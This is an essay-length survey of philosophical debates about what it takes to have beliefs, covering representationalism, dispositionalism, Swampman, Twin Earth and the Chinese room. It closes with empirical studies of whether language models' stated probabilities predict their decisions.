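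Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could show which beliefs a person has stored. Other things being equal, drawing an inference takes longer than retrieving a sentence, so someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should confirm this faster than that there are fewer than 127. They admit that other things are often not equal, since recalling an old password may take longer than inferring something one has never considered. Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could separate stored beliefs from derived ones, because they also depend on the wording of the question and much else. Comparisons across many people and questions could reduce this problem. But even a clear difference in speed could arise if people stored something like the robot's map and some facts were easier to read off it than others. None of these facts would then be a core belief in the sense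 of a separately stored sentence.

### Which representation causes the action

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel adds the "Problem of Causal Specification". In his example, Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer. According to Specificity, there must be a fact about which representation she has retrieved. It might be that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place, or some exact combination of these and a billion others. Schwitzgebel thinks the question of which one she retrieved has no answer. If somebody explains that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to scan her brain and announce that the explanation was wrong because her belief was really about Lucky Lager.

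A representationalist could reply that Cynthia has one detailed representation, perhaps a labelled map of the kitchen, and that all these descriptions are rough ways of reporting it. This is clearly right for the household robot. It goes to the chest because of its map, and "it believes the pills are in the second drawer" and "it believes the pills are in the chest" both describe the map correctly. Schwitzgebel objects that Presence then fails, because nothing in the map has exactly the content of either belief. He also doubts that anyone could retrieve such a complex representation all at once. If Cynthia retrieves only part of it, the representationalist must again say which part.

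That question seems much less worrying for a map than for a list of sentences. An engineer could find out which regions of the robot's map its planning program had read before the arm moved. The answer would not single out one English sentence, but there is no reason to expect it to. The objection therefore succeeds against Fodor's sentences and a strict reading of Presence, but not against stored representations in general.

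### Networks that store everything together

The reply about the map assumes that some part of the system carries the information about the pills. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe a kind of memory in which no part does this. They argue that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon begin with the ordinary assumptions about beliefs that they call "propositional modularity". Beliefs have contents, they cause actions and other beliefs, and they are functionally discrete, so a person can normally gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and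 came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People assume that there is a fact about which of these he relied on.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They represented each sentence as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. A standard learning procedure adjusted the strengths of the connections, called weights, and a number called a bias for each hidden and output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1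 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

A network of this size has 68 weights and five biases, and each answer depends on many of them. No weight or unit stands for the fact that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs and fur played a part when it classified "Cats have paws" as true. By contrast, in older models of memory each fact had its own node in a diagram, so a researcher could remove one fact or see which facts a search had activated.

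They trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The extra sentence produced many differences across the whole network, none of which was the representation of the new fact, whereas an older model would have needed only one new node. A network trained on a few more or a few fewer sentences would be different again. All of these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no feature, described in terms of weights and units, that the networks share and that psychologists could use in a law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

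Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if such models are the best account of human memory, eliminativists are right that there are no beliefs. They do not claim that human memory works like this, and they list reasons to doubt it. For example, people can learn where the car keys are from a single remark, while the paper's network would need retraining.

Some critics suggest that the networks do store beliefs separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but say that it is up to the critics to find one. They have some reason to be less confident, because with 73 numbers to adjust and only sixteen answers to control, some combination of small changes should normally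 shift one answer and hardly affect the others. Someone could then edit the network's "opinion" about dogs and fur. However, being able to change one answer does not show that the information behind it is active in some judgments and idle in others, as the assumption about Clouseau requires.

Other critics identify the belief with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes "Dogs have fur". Network A's four hidden units have a distinctive set of values for that sentence. But the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one cannot be active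 while another is inactive.

A more radical response is that ordinary people make no assumptions about how the mind stores information, so no discovery about networks could refute them. The philosopher Radu Bogdan argues that commonsense psychology is a social practice of sharing information from and about other people, and does not depend on the mind having a particular architecture. Dispositionalists can agree, because a person whose memory was a vast version of Network A would still say that dogs have fur, expect hairs on the sofa and be surprised by a hairless spaniel.

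Bogdan and the dispositionalists seem right that few people would stop attributing beliefs because of a discovery about weights. But the example of Clouseau is hard to explain away, because we do ask which of two reasons someone acted on. His beliefs about the hotel and the train are also more distinct from each other than Cynthia's beliefs about beer and Lucky Lager, which are nearly the same belief under two descriptions. Common sense therefore allows us to leave Schwitzgebel's question about Cynthia unanswered and still expect an answer about Clouseau. A dispositionalist could look for that answer by asking what Clouseau would have concluded if he had not known about the hotel. This will not always work, since he might then have relied on the train.

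### Believing something only partly

Schwitzgebel's remaining objection concerns people who seem neither to believe something nor to lack the belief. He once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend. Over the years he became unable to recall it, though he could still have picked it out from a list, and later he could not reliably do even that. The belief did not disappear at any one moment. In another example, Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally beautiful, but responds more favourably to pictures that fit conventional white standards. In a third, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, tells his wife and plans another route, then drives towards the bridge as usual the next morning.

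For a dispositionalist, each of these people fits the pattern of a believer in some ways and not in others, just as someone may be talkative with friends and shy at work. Once we have described all the person's dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about what he or she believes. Schwitzgebel thinks a representationalist has to give a yes-or-no answer, because a sentence is either in the belief box or not.

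Moore and Botterill reply that these cases have different explanations, which the dispositionalist fails to distinguish. The forgotten name is probably still in memory but hard to retrieve, which is why a list of names helps. Other people have two conflicting beliefs that come into play at different times. Antonio, for example, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but finds the arguments against one convincing in a debate. Juliet and Ben may each have a conscious belief alongside a state that operates unconsciously, such as Ben's habit of driving over the bridge.

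These distinctions matter in practice because a hint would help someone who cannot retrieve a stored name but not someone who has lost it. Ben needs a reminder at the right moment, but Juliet may need something that changes how she responds to faces. A dispositionalist can include the effects of hints and reminders in the pattern of dispositions, but usually only after someone has thought to test for them, and a theory about storage suggests what to test.

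Storing beliefs in separate "fragments" would also explain how people live with contradictions. Lewis once believed that a street and a nearby railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. If he used these beliefs on different occasions, he need not have noticed the conflict. Schwitzgebel sees no need to attribute contradictory beliefs to anyone. Saying that someone believes both things makes sense only if we add that the person acts one way in some situations and another way in others, and he thinks this addition tells us everything we wanted to know. Because he holds that "representation is not belief", he is still willing to say that the person has contradictory representations.

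Moore and Botterill say that having a representation that P does not settle what someone "really believes at the personal level", because the representation may influence only one part of the mind, or do so only once in a lifetime. Belief, on their view, requires the right sort of influence, and influence comes in degrees. This answers the charge that representationalists must give a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone believes something. But it also makes the degree of belief depend on how widely the representation affects what she does, feels and infers, which is nearly what dispositionalists measure.

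Mandelbaum holds that anyone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, at least for a while, even if they reject it immediately, because the mind stores the sentence and it begins to affect other thoughts. Such a state may well be worth studying, but most people would not call it a belief.

### A theory in two layers

Schwitzgebel offers a partial compromise in *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (Schwitzgebel 2024). The upper layer is the pattern of dispositions, which makes it true that someone believes something. The lower layer is whatever produces that pattern in a particular kind of creature. In humans, this could turn out to be a set of sentences in a language of thought. Having those sentences would then count as believing, but only because they produce the right dispositions. He reports that he and Mandelbaum have found, in conversation, that this partly reconciles their views.

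Schwitzgebel supports the upper layer with the story of Rudolfo, an alien who eats oak trees whole and works in the United States as a tax attorney. Rudolfo files his clients' returns on time, worries about late ones and feels sincere when he says that taxes are due on April 15. Schwitzgebel asks whether we would have to examine Rudolfo's insides to find out whether he believes this. If so, we do not yet know that he believes it, which seems absurd. If not, the right dispositions are enough, and requiring a certain architecture adds nothing.

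The last step needs more support. It may be that only a system with stored representations could handle tax law so flexibly, and that this is why we don't need to open Rudolfo. His behaviour would then be excellent evidence of what is inside him, and the requirement would still be a claim that could be false. A visitor can likewise rule out a complete lookup table without opening the respondent, because the table would not fit in the room. Schwitzgebel's dilemma is more effective against someone who requires a particular human format, such as sentences, since Rudolfo could plausibly do without it.

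Moore and Botterill doubt that the upper layer is enough by itself. Like Chisholm and Geach, they stress that what a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants, and they conclude that most beliefs have no characteristic pattern of behaviour. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do nothing, except say so if they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill compare defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes by each means of transport. The distance explains the times, but they also depend on much else.

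A liberal dispositionalist can add more dispositions to the pattern for the belief about Napoleon's death. The believer would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would infer that he died on an island. But each addition depends on what else the person believes, and Schwitzgebel admits some sympathy with the criticism that his qualifications about other beliefs and desires are "too hand-wavy". The comparison with distance fairly describes how most people think of belief, as one thing that explains many reactions.

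Whether a single kind of state underlies belief in everyone is partly a question for psychologists. If they found that one kind of state always produced the right dispositions, it would be natural to define belief by that state, as doctors came to define polio by infection with the virus rather than by its symptoms. This finding is less likely if, as Moore and Botterill hold, people store some beliefs as maps, some as images and some as sentences. Those states would have no common format, but they would all carry information that the mind uses in certain ways. Representationalism without a single format is therefore a form of functionalism that also requires the state playing the role of a belief to carry the belief's content.

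A dispositionalist can accept all of this about human beings and still reject the condition. The two sides would then disagree only about a system that had the right dispositions but no separable state with the right content. A greatly enlarged Network A might be such a system. Schwitzgebel would attribute beliefs to it if it also had the right experiences, while Ramsey and colleagues would say it had no beliefs. A representationalist would first look for a hidden code.

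## Whether history, contact with the world or consciousness is also required

A symbol's shape does not make it stand for pills, so a representationalist who finds a mental sentence in the woman's head must still explain why it means what it does. A functionalist must do the same for whatever state plays the role of her belief. Some philosophers look for the explanation in the believer's past or surroundings. Others hold that a system could be organized just as she is and still believe nothing, because it lacks understanding or conscious experience.

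The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes what gives a state any content from what gives it one particular content. For example, a woman's surroundings might determine which drawer her belief is about, even if she could have beliefs without those surroundings.

### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell him from Davidson. But Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and means nothing by "house", since he never learned the word. Nor did Davidson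 see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

Swampman's brain states affect one another and his behaviour just as Davidson's did. If Swampman has no beliefs, a system needs more than the right behaviour and inner organization to have them. Davidson held that it also needs a history of interacting with the things it thinks about. He added that Swampman only needs time to acquire that history.

In *On Swampkinds*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1996) argues that thinking also requires an evolutionary history. She had described a similar double in 1984, and her main concern is that it has no such history. She argues that an activity with no purpose is not thinking, just as an organ that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye. Nothing in Swampman's head is there because it helped ancestors form beliefs, so she concludes that he "thinks not at all".

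### Content as what a state is for

Millikan's condition belongs to a theory of content that she and Fred Dretske developed in different versions, partly to explain how beliefs can be false. The theory explains a mental state's content by its function, and a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why natural selection preserved hearts. If a mental state instead represented whatever caused it, error would be hard to explain. When Joan mistook a small fox for a cat, the fox would have caused her "cat" state, so that state would mean "a cat or a small fox" and she would have made no mistake.

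Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On his account, a state indicates that something is so only if it is so and, given suitable background conditions, the state guarantees it. A state therefore cannot indicate a falsehood, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

Dretske also saw that a state's function may not settle what it represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards low-oxygen sediment, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby leads them up to their death. We can say either that their magnets failed to indicate where the low-oxygen sediment was or that they correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both kinds of indication, so the magnets' function does not settle which description is right. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature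 represents something determinately only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later seems to have dropped this general requirement but still held that content needs learning to explain behaviour.

Millikan considers both how a representation arises and how a system uses it. One part of a system, or one animal, produces the representation and another responds to it. The content is whatever must be true for the response to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near, so a splash means danger at that place and time. It can mean this even if most splashes are false alarms.

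Both theories allow a belief to have a function even if people did not evolve to have that belief, as with beliefs about paracetamol. A state can get its function from learning or from the mechanism that produces it. In one of Millikan's examples, a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism's function is to make patterns that hide it. The woman's belief about the second drawer could get its function in a similar way.

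Swampman's states have no functions of this kind, so on both theories they have no content. Dretske accepted this and compared Swampman to a car that forms by chance as an exact copy of his own. The needle on its dashboard does not represent the amount of fuel, because nothing gave it that function. But Dretske holds that learning can confer functions, so Swampman should begin to have beliefs as he learns. Millikan holds that evolution must determine how learning gives thoughts their objects, so on her theory even a lifetime of experience would apparently not give him beliefs.

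The requirement does not exclude machines as such. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training a language model preserves settings that reduce its errors, much as natural selection preserves traits that help animals reproduce. They argue that it makes no difference that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since both processes provide a goal and a standard of normal working. A critic could object that the only goal in training is predicting text. On Millikan's theory, whether the model's inner states can represent anything else depends on how the settings reduced errors. If they did so only when some inner state matched the position of a piece on a game board, that state could represent the position.

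### Whether Swampman refutes the theory

Many philosophers think it is obvious that Swampman has beliefs. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, all philosophers who wanted some scientific account of content. The main reason they gave for rejecting theories of content based on selection was that Swampman obviously has beliefs. Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel also have no general reason to care about a believer's past.

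Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends teleosemantics but first presents a strong case against it. Content helps explain why actions succeed. A frog that shoots out its tongue in response to a signal from its eye catches an insect if there is one at the location the signal represents. But a theory can explain this without mentioning the past, for example by defining a belief's truth condition as the circumstance in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires. If Swampman wants a pill and opens the second drawer, he gets one only if the pills are there, whatever his history. Papineau admits it seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the swamp water or the attractions of the dry bank.

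He nevertheless concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". In 2001 he had left this open, defending the theory only as a claim about the actual world. He now argues that representation is a natural kind, like water. People recognised water by its look and taste before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. A liquid that only looked and tasted like water would be fake water. Similarly, Swampman has the features by which people recognise believers but lacks the selection history that makes something a believer.

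Peter Schulte objects that the two cases are different. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but the present structure of Davidson's brain, which Swampman shares, explains Davidson's dispositions. Papineau replies that a kind's essence has to explain why its members have so many features in common. Very different animals have separate parts for producing and using representations, recognise the same thing under varied conditions, and adjust their responses by learning. Many of these systems evolved independently, as sophisticated eyes did in dozens of lineages, so similar selection pressures, rather than a shared ancestor, can explain the likeness.

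This explains well why the features occur together in animals, but it is less clear that something with all the features and no such history must fall outside the kind. Chemists have a reason to separate fake water from real water, because their present structures differ. But Swampman would do, feel and infer everything that Davidson would, and Papineau himself says that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. Someone looking for the pills could rely on Swampman's next answer just as they could have relied on Davidson's.

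Millikan argues instead that present dispositions cannot settle what a thought is about. Suppose Swampman sees Elise, the sister of Davidson's wife, in the garden, takes her for Davidson's wife and never finds out. If his thought is about the wife, he has made a mistake. But he would respond in the same way to the wife, to Elise at that distance and to any perfect lookalike. To count only some of these responses as correct, we have to say which conditions are normal for recognising someone, and Millikan argues that only history can settle that.

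A defender of Swampman can answer part of this argument. If he would correct himself after looking more closely at Elise, that is present evidence that he had made a mistake. But the perfect lookalike would fool him forever, and it is hard to see what could make his thought about Davidson's wife rather than the lookalike, except past contact with one of them. The argument therefore supports a historical condition on thoughts about particular people and things, but it gives much less reason to deny that Swampman can think he is standing in something wet.

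### Twin Earth

Putnam had already used duplicates to show that content can depend on surroundings. In the 1970s he imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition from H₂O, which he called XYZ. It looks and tastes the same as water. Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth could both say "There's water in the glass" while in the same inner state. (The story ignores the water in their bodies.) Putnam held that the first woman's word refers to H₂O and the second woman's to XYZ. If a traveller gave the woman on Earth a glass of XYZ, she would be wrong to call it water, though her twin would be right.

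Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, but Davidson and others extended it to beliefs. Suppose the woman with the pills has an exact duplicate in an identical flat far away, and each believes her pills are in the second drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills in only one flat, one belief becomes false while the other stays true. Nothing has changed in either woman's head, so their beliefs must have had different contents all along.

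The Twin Earth case supports the view that what a belief is about depends partly on what its owner has had contact with. But it does not show that a system without such contact has no beliefs, because both twins have beliefs. Many functionalists accept the result. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, for instance, describe the inputs and outputs of a belief by their relation to the world, so drinking H₂O and drinking XYZ can belong to different roles. Other philosophers say that the twins also share a "narrow" content, which explains why they behave alike.

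Twin Earth does not show that beliefs are outside the head. Davidson compared beliefs to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though only the sun can cause it. An identical red patch caused by a lamp would not be sunburn.

A stronger condition would require a system to have some contact with the world for its states to have any content. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a very clever octopus that taps a cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen anything they mention. Bender and Koller claim that when one islander describes a new catapult, the octopus cannot connect the words with anything. They think the same is true of a system trained only on text.

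Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text about cats is itself partly caused by cats, so a system trained on it is connected to them by a long causal chain. The octopus might also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about particles they cannot see. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult, since that depends on what goes on inside the octopus. Their point about causal chains seems right, because most people's beliefs about Jakarta also come entirely from what others have said, written or filmed. However, these people have seen other cities, while the octopus has seen nothing on land. This may limit what it can understand about catapults, but its states may still be about something.

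### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could run any program whatever and still understand nothing. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which characters to write in response to which shapes, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He later put the argument in general terms:

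1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Handling symbols according to their shape is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support premise 3. Searle handles the symbols exactly as a computer would, but he does not know what they are about.

A functionalist can agree that Block's lookup-table machine doesn't think, because it only finds stored replies. The man in the Chinese room can follow any program, including one organized just as functionalists require, so the argument targets functionalism itself. Suppose a visitor passes in a note in Chinese saying that she has moved the pills to the top drawer. Following the rules, the man erases one character on a sheet of paper and writes another. His later replies about where the pills are, which drawer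 to open and what else is in it all depend on that sheet. The sheet plays much of the role of a belief about the pills, though the man does not know that it has anything to do with them.

According to the "systems reply", the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the sheets of paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also accused his critics of begging the question by simply insisting that the system understands.

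However, if someone asks the man who has memorized everything where the pills are, he will say in English that he has no idea, but if the question is in Chinese, he will write that they are in the top drawer. What he learns in one language does not affect what he says in the other. We would expect this if his head contained two separate sets of beliefs, as one computer can run two programs. If so, his sincere denial in English is no evidence about the other set. Searle's answer therefore leaves open whether the Chinese-speaking system believes anything.

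The "robot reply" is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera and arms to connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle responded that anyone who asks for these connections has conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He also argued that the connections would not help. If he sat inside the robot, the camera would only send him more characters, and some of the characters he sent out would move the arms without his knowing it.

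A functionalist can concede this and give up very little. If Twin Earth shows that content depends partly on surroundings, no program alone could settle what a system's beliefs are about. The second point again depends on the man's ignorance, so the systems reply applies to it as well.

Chalmers replied to the general argument with a parody. Recipes are purely formal, and nothing purely formal is crumbly, but it does not follow that a cake made from a recipe cannot be crumbly. A running program is likewise a physical process with causes and effects, not just a list of rules. Searle answered this kind of objection by saying that a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a computer model of someone doing a sum does produce the sum. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether believing is more like raining or more like adding.

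Searle called people machines of a kind, and allowed that an artificial machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he never identified those powers, so his view gives no way to tell whether a particular machine has beliefs. In later versions of his Chinese room argument, he made consciousness the main issue.

### Whether a believer must be conscious

People keep their beliefs while they sleep, so a belief need not be conscious all the time. Searle argued in 1992 that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Someone can believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is H₂O in it. One of Searle's reasons was that no facts about neurons or behaviour determine which of these she believes, and that only the way she would consciously think of the liquid does. On his view, an unconscious state gets its exact content from its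 ability to produce conscious thoughts.

Representationalists can explain the difference without consciousness, by saying that she has two symbols and does not know that they stand for the same substance. Millikan calls Searle's condition dogmatic and compares it to nineteenth-century resistance to the idea of nonconscious thought, which had seemed contradictory. If some states were related to the world exactly as thoughts are, except that nobody could become aware of them, Millikan sees no good reason to deny that they are about things. One could defend Swampman in much the same way, since he is like an ordinary thinker in everything except his past. Millikan would answer that his past matters because nothing else can settle what his thoughts refer to. Searle made a similar claim for consciousness, so a critic of either view has to show that something else could settle it.

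Schwitzgebel's condition is weaker than Searle's because it lets a system with no experiences be a borderline believer, though not a full one. Such a system fits an important part of the pattern of dispositions but departs sharply from another. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about it probably differ. He also argues, on practical grounds, that we care about a friend's thoughts and feelings as well as her actions, and that we would be missing something if she said one thing while silently thinking the opposite.

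Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that most theories of belief, including most versions of dispositionalism, functionalism and representationalism, do not require experience. They suggest that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether their inner workings could produce consciousness. They also point out that dispositions to enter other mental states are enough to answer the usual objections to behaviourism, and that Schwitzgebel had not, to their knowledge, shown that adding experiences explains anything more.

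The number of theories on their side is weak evidence, since the question is whether those theories are right. The alien example is a better argument. Schwitzgebel himself uses the story of Rudolfo, an alien tax attorney, to argue that we can know what someone believes without examining their architecture, and it seems we can also know this without first establishing that they are conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that Rudolfo's behaviour is good evidence that he is conscious. But then anyone who seriously doubted that Rudolfo is conscious would also have to doubt that he fully believes taxes are due in April, which many people would find strange.

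The practical argument partly answers the complaint that experiences add nothing, because people care about one another's inner lives. But it does not show that one word has to cover both interests. We could say what someone believes and then ask separately what having that belief is like for her.

### "Belief\*"

Schwitzgebel offers a separate word for much the same reason. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious, while needing a convenient way to describe what machines will do. He therefore defines "belief\*" as having the right behavioural dispositions, together with dispositions to enter other states that can themselves be defined by behaviour. Experience plays no part in it. A language model believes\* that P if, roughly, it meets these conditions:

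- When someone asks about P, it consistently answers that P.
- It often produces P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it or denies what obviously follows from it.
- It combines P with its other beliefs\* to reach conclusions that matter to what it is writing.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

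Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions vague because ordinary belief also has vague boundaries. Whether a system meets the conditions well enough depends on why someone is asking.

He also describes a nursing robot that keeps a patient's pills in the second drawer. While the robot is away, somebody secretly moves them. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anyone has moved the pills and starts to search. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. Psychologists use a similar test to find out whether young children understand that other people can have false beliefs.

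A nurse who needs to know where the robot will look can say that it believes\* the pills are in the second drawer, and she doesn't first have to decide whether it has experiences. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk and that the meaning of "belief" will change. People would presumably still care which machines were conscious, but they would need other words to discuss it.

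## Whether the behaviour of language models fits the attribution of beliefs

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one "token" (a word or part of a word) at a time. A large neural network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict text that people have written, then train it further to give better replies. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer.

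As *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains, these probabilities concern the next token, not how strongly the model believes anything. If a visitor asks where the pills are, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to "In" and 0.3 to "They're", but either word could begin the answer that the pills are in the second drawer. To find out what the model believes, if anything, one can look for states inside it or, as interpretationists do, for a pattern in its answers.

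### One hidden number behind many answers

Under the interpretationist test that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set out to measure how well such predictions work for nine language models.

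They collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to discover which of them are secretly werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a survey experiment and judges which of two groups gave the higher average answer.

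Each model answered sixteen questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The other twelve also asked for decisions, but specified when to act. They used three framings, each at four levels. At one of these levels, the kidney questions amounted to this:

| Framing | Instruction |
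|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the disease is at least 33.3% likely. |
| Bet | Accepting wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. |
| Costs | Missing a patient who has the disease is twice as bad as screening one who does not. |

These instructions are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result. If the probability of disease is *p*, accepting the bet gains an expected 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points, which is positive when *p* is above one third. In the third framing, not screening loses an expected 2*p* points and screening loses an expected 1 − *p*, and these are also equal when *p* is one third. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used odds of 2, 4, 9 and 19 to one, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that gives the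 disease a probability of 60% and then refuses the bet at two to one gives up an expected 0.8 points.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. When the model states a probability, the number it gives should be *z* on average. For decisions, their formula amounts to this:

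> odds of acting = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^β

Here *t* is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β measures how sharply its choice depends on *z*. If *t* is one third and β is 4, the model acts about 6% of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 94% of the time when *z* is 0.5. If β is 0.5 instead, these figures are 41% and 59%, so knowing *z* hardly helps to predict the choice. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes action more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number with enough digits could encode any behaviour.

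They estimated *t* and β for each question from one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. One of their scores, the concordance index, measures how often the predictions correctly rank pairs of cases in which the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

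For the best models, the predictions were accurate even for a framing or domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. The stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did worse on both measures. They also showed framing effects, often requiring a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models may have something like a degree of belief, but do not translate it consistently into probabilities and odds. A person can likewise have a steady sense of what is likely and still judge bets badly.

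### What a high score leaves open

Goldstein and Lederman's test concerns desires as well as beliefs, but in most of these questions the instructions supply the desires by telling the model what to count as a gain or a loss. There is less evidence that models have coherent preferences of their own. *Incoherent Values?* describes a test for a model that prefers A to B. If the model also prefers B to A+, an improved version of A, its preferences are circular. The preprint concludes that language models are still some way from being fully coherent agents.

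Something much simpler than a believer could also score highly. Many clinics use formulas that turn a patient's age, blood pressure and medical history into a risk of disease. A program that computed this risk and compared it with the threshold in each question could score almost perfectly on the kidney cases. Dennett might grant it a few beliefs, as he does the thermostat, but hardly anyone would call it a believer on this evidence alone. The same language model can also follow a game of Werewolf and forecast the result of an experiment, which makes it more useful to attribute beliefs to the model. But each question concerns a single yes-or-no matter, and Smolin and Wilder do not test whether a model keeps to its beliefs through a longer task.

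The models' scores depend only on the questions and answers, so a lookup table that gave the same answers would get the same scores. For these cases the table would need only 24,000 entries per model, but somebody would have to fill it in after seeing the questions. A table prepared in advance for any patient, game or survey would be impossibly large, as Shieber's calculations about conversation suggest. The results are therefore good evidence that the models do not merely look up stored replies. But they do not help an interpretationist answer Block, who asked what we should say about such a table if one existed.

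Smolin and Wilder make only a claim about usefulness. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that language models believe anything.

### When words and actions come apart

Other experiments have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability of diabetes from each, then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a second probability. The models also judged how likely the remaining measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if not. Bayes' theorem determines what the second probability should be, given the first and these judgments. The calculation is the same multiplication of odds that let the visitor tell the household robot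 from the device with a list.

The models were far from following this rule. The second probability was typically about 24 percentage points from the correct one for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50 points for the least consistent, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had seen more evidence by then.

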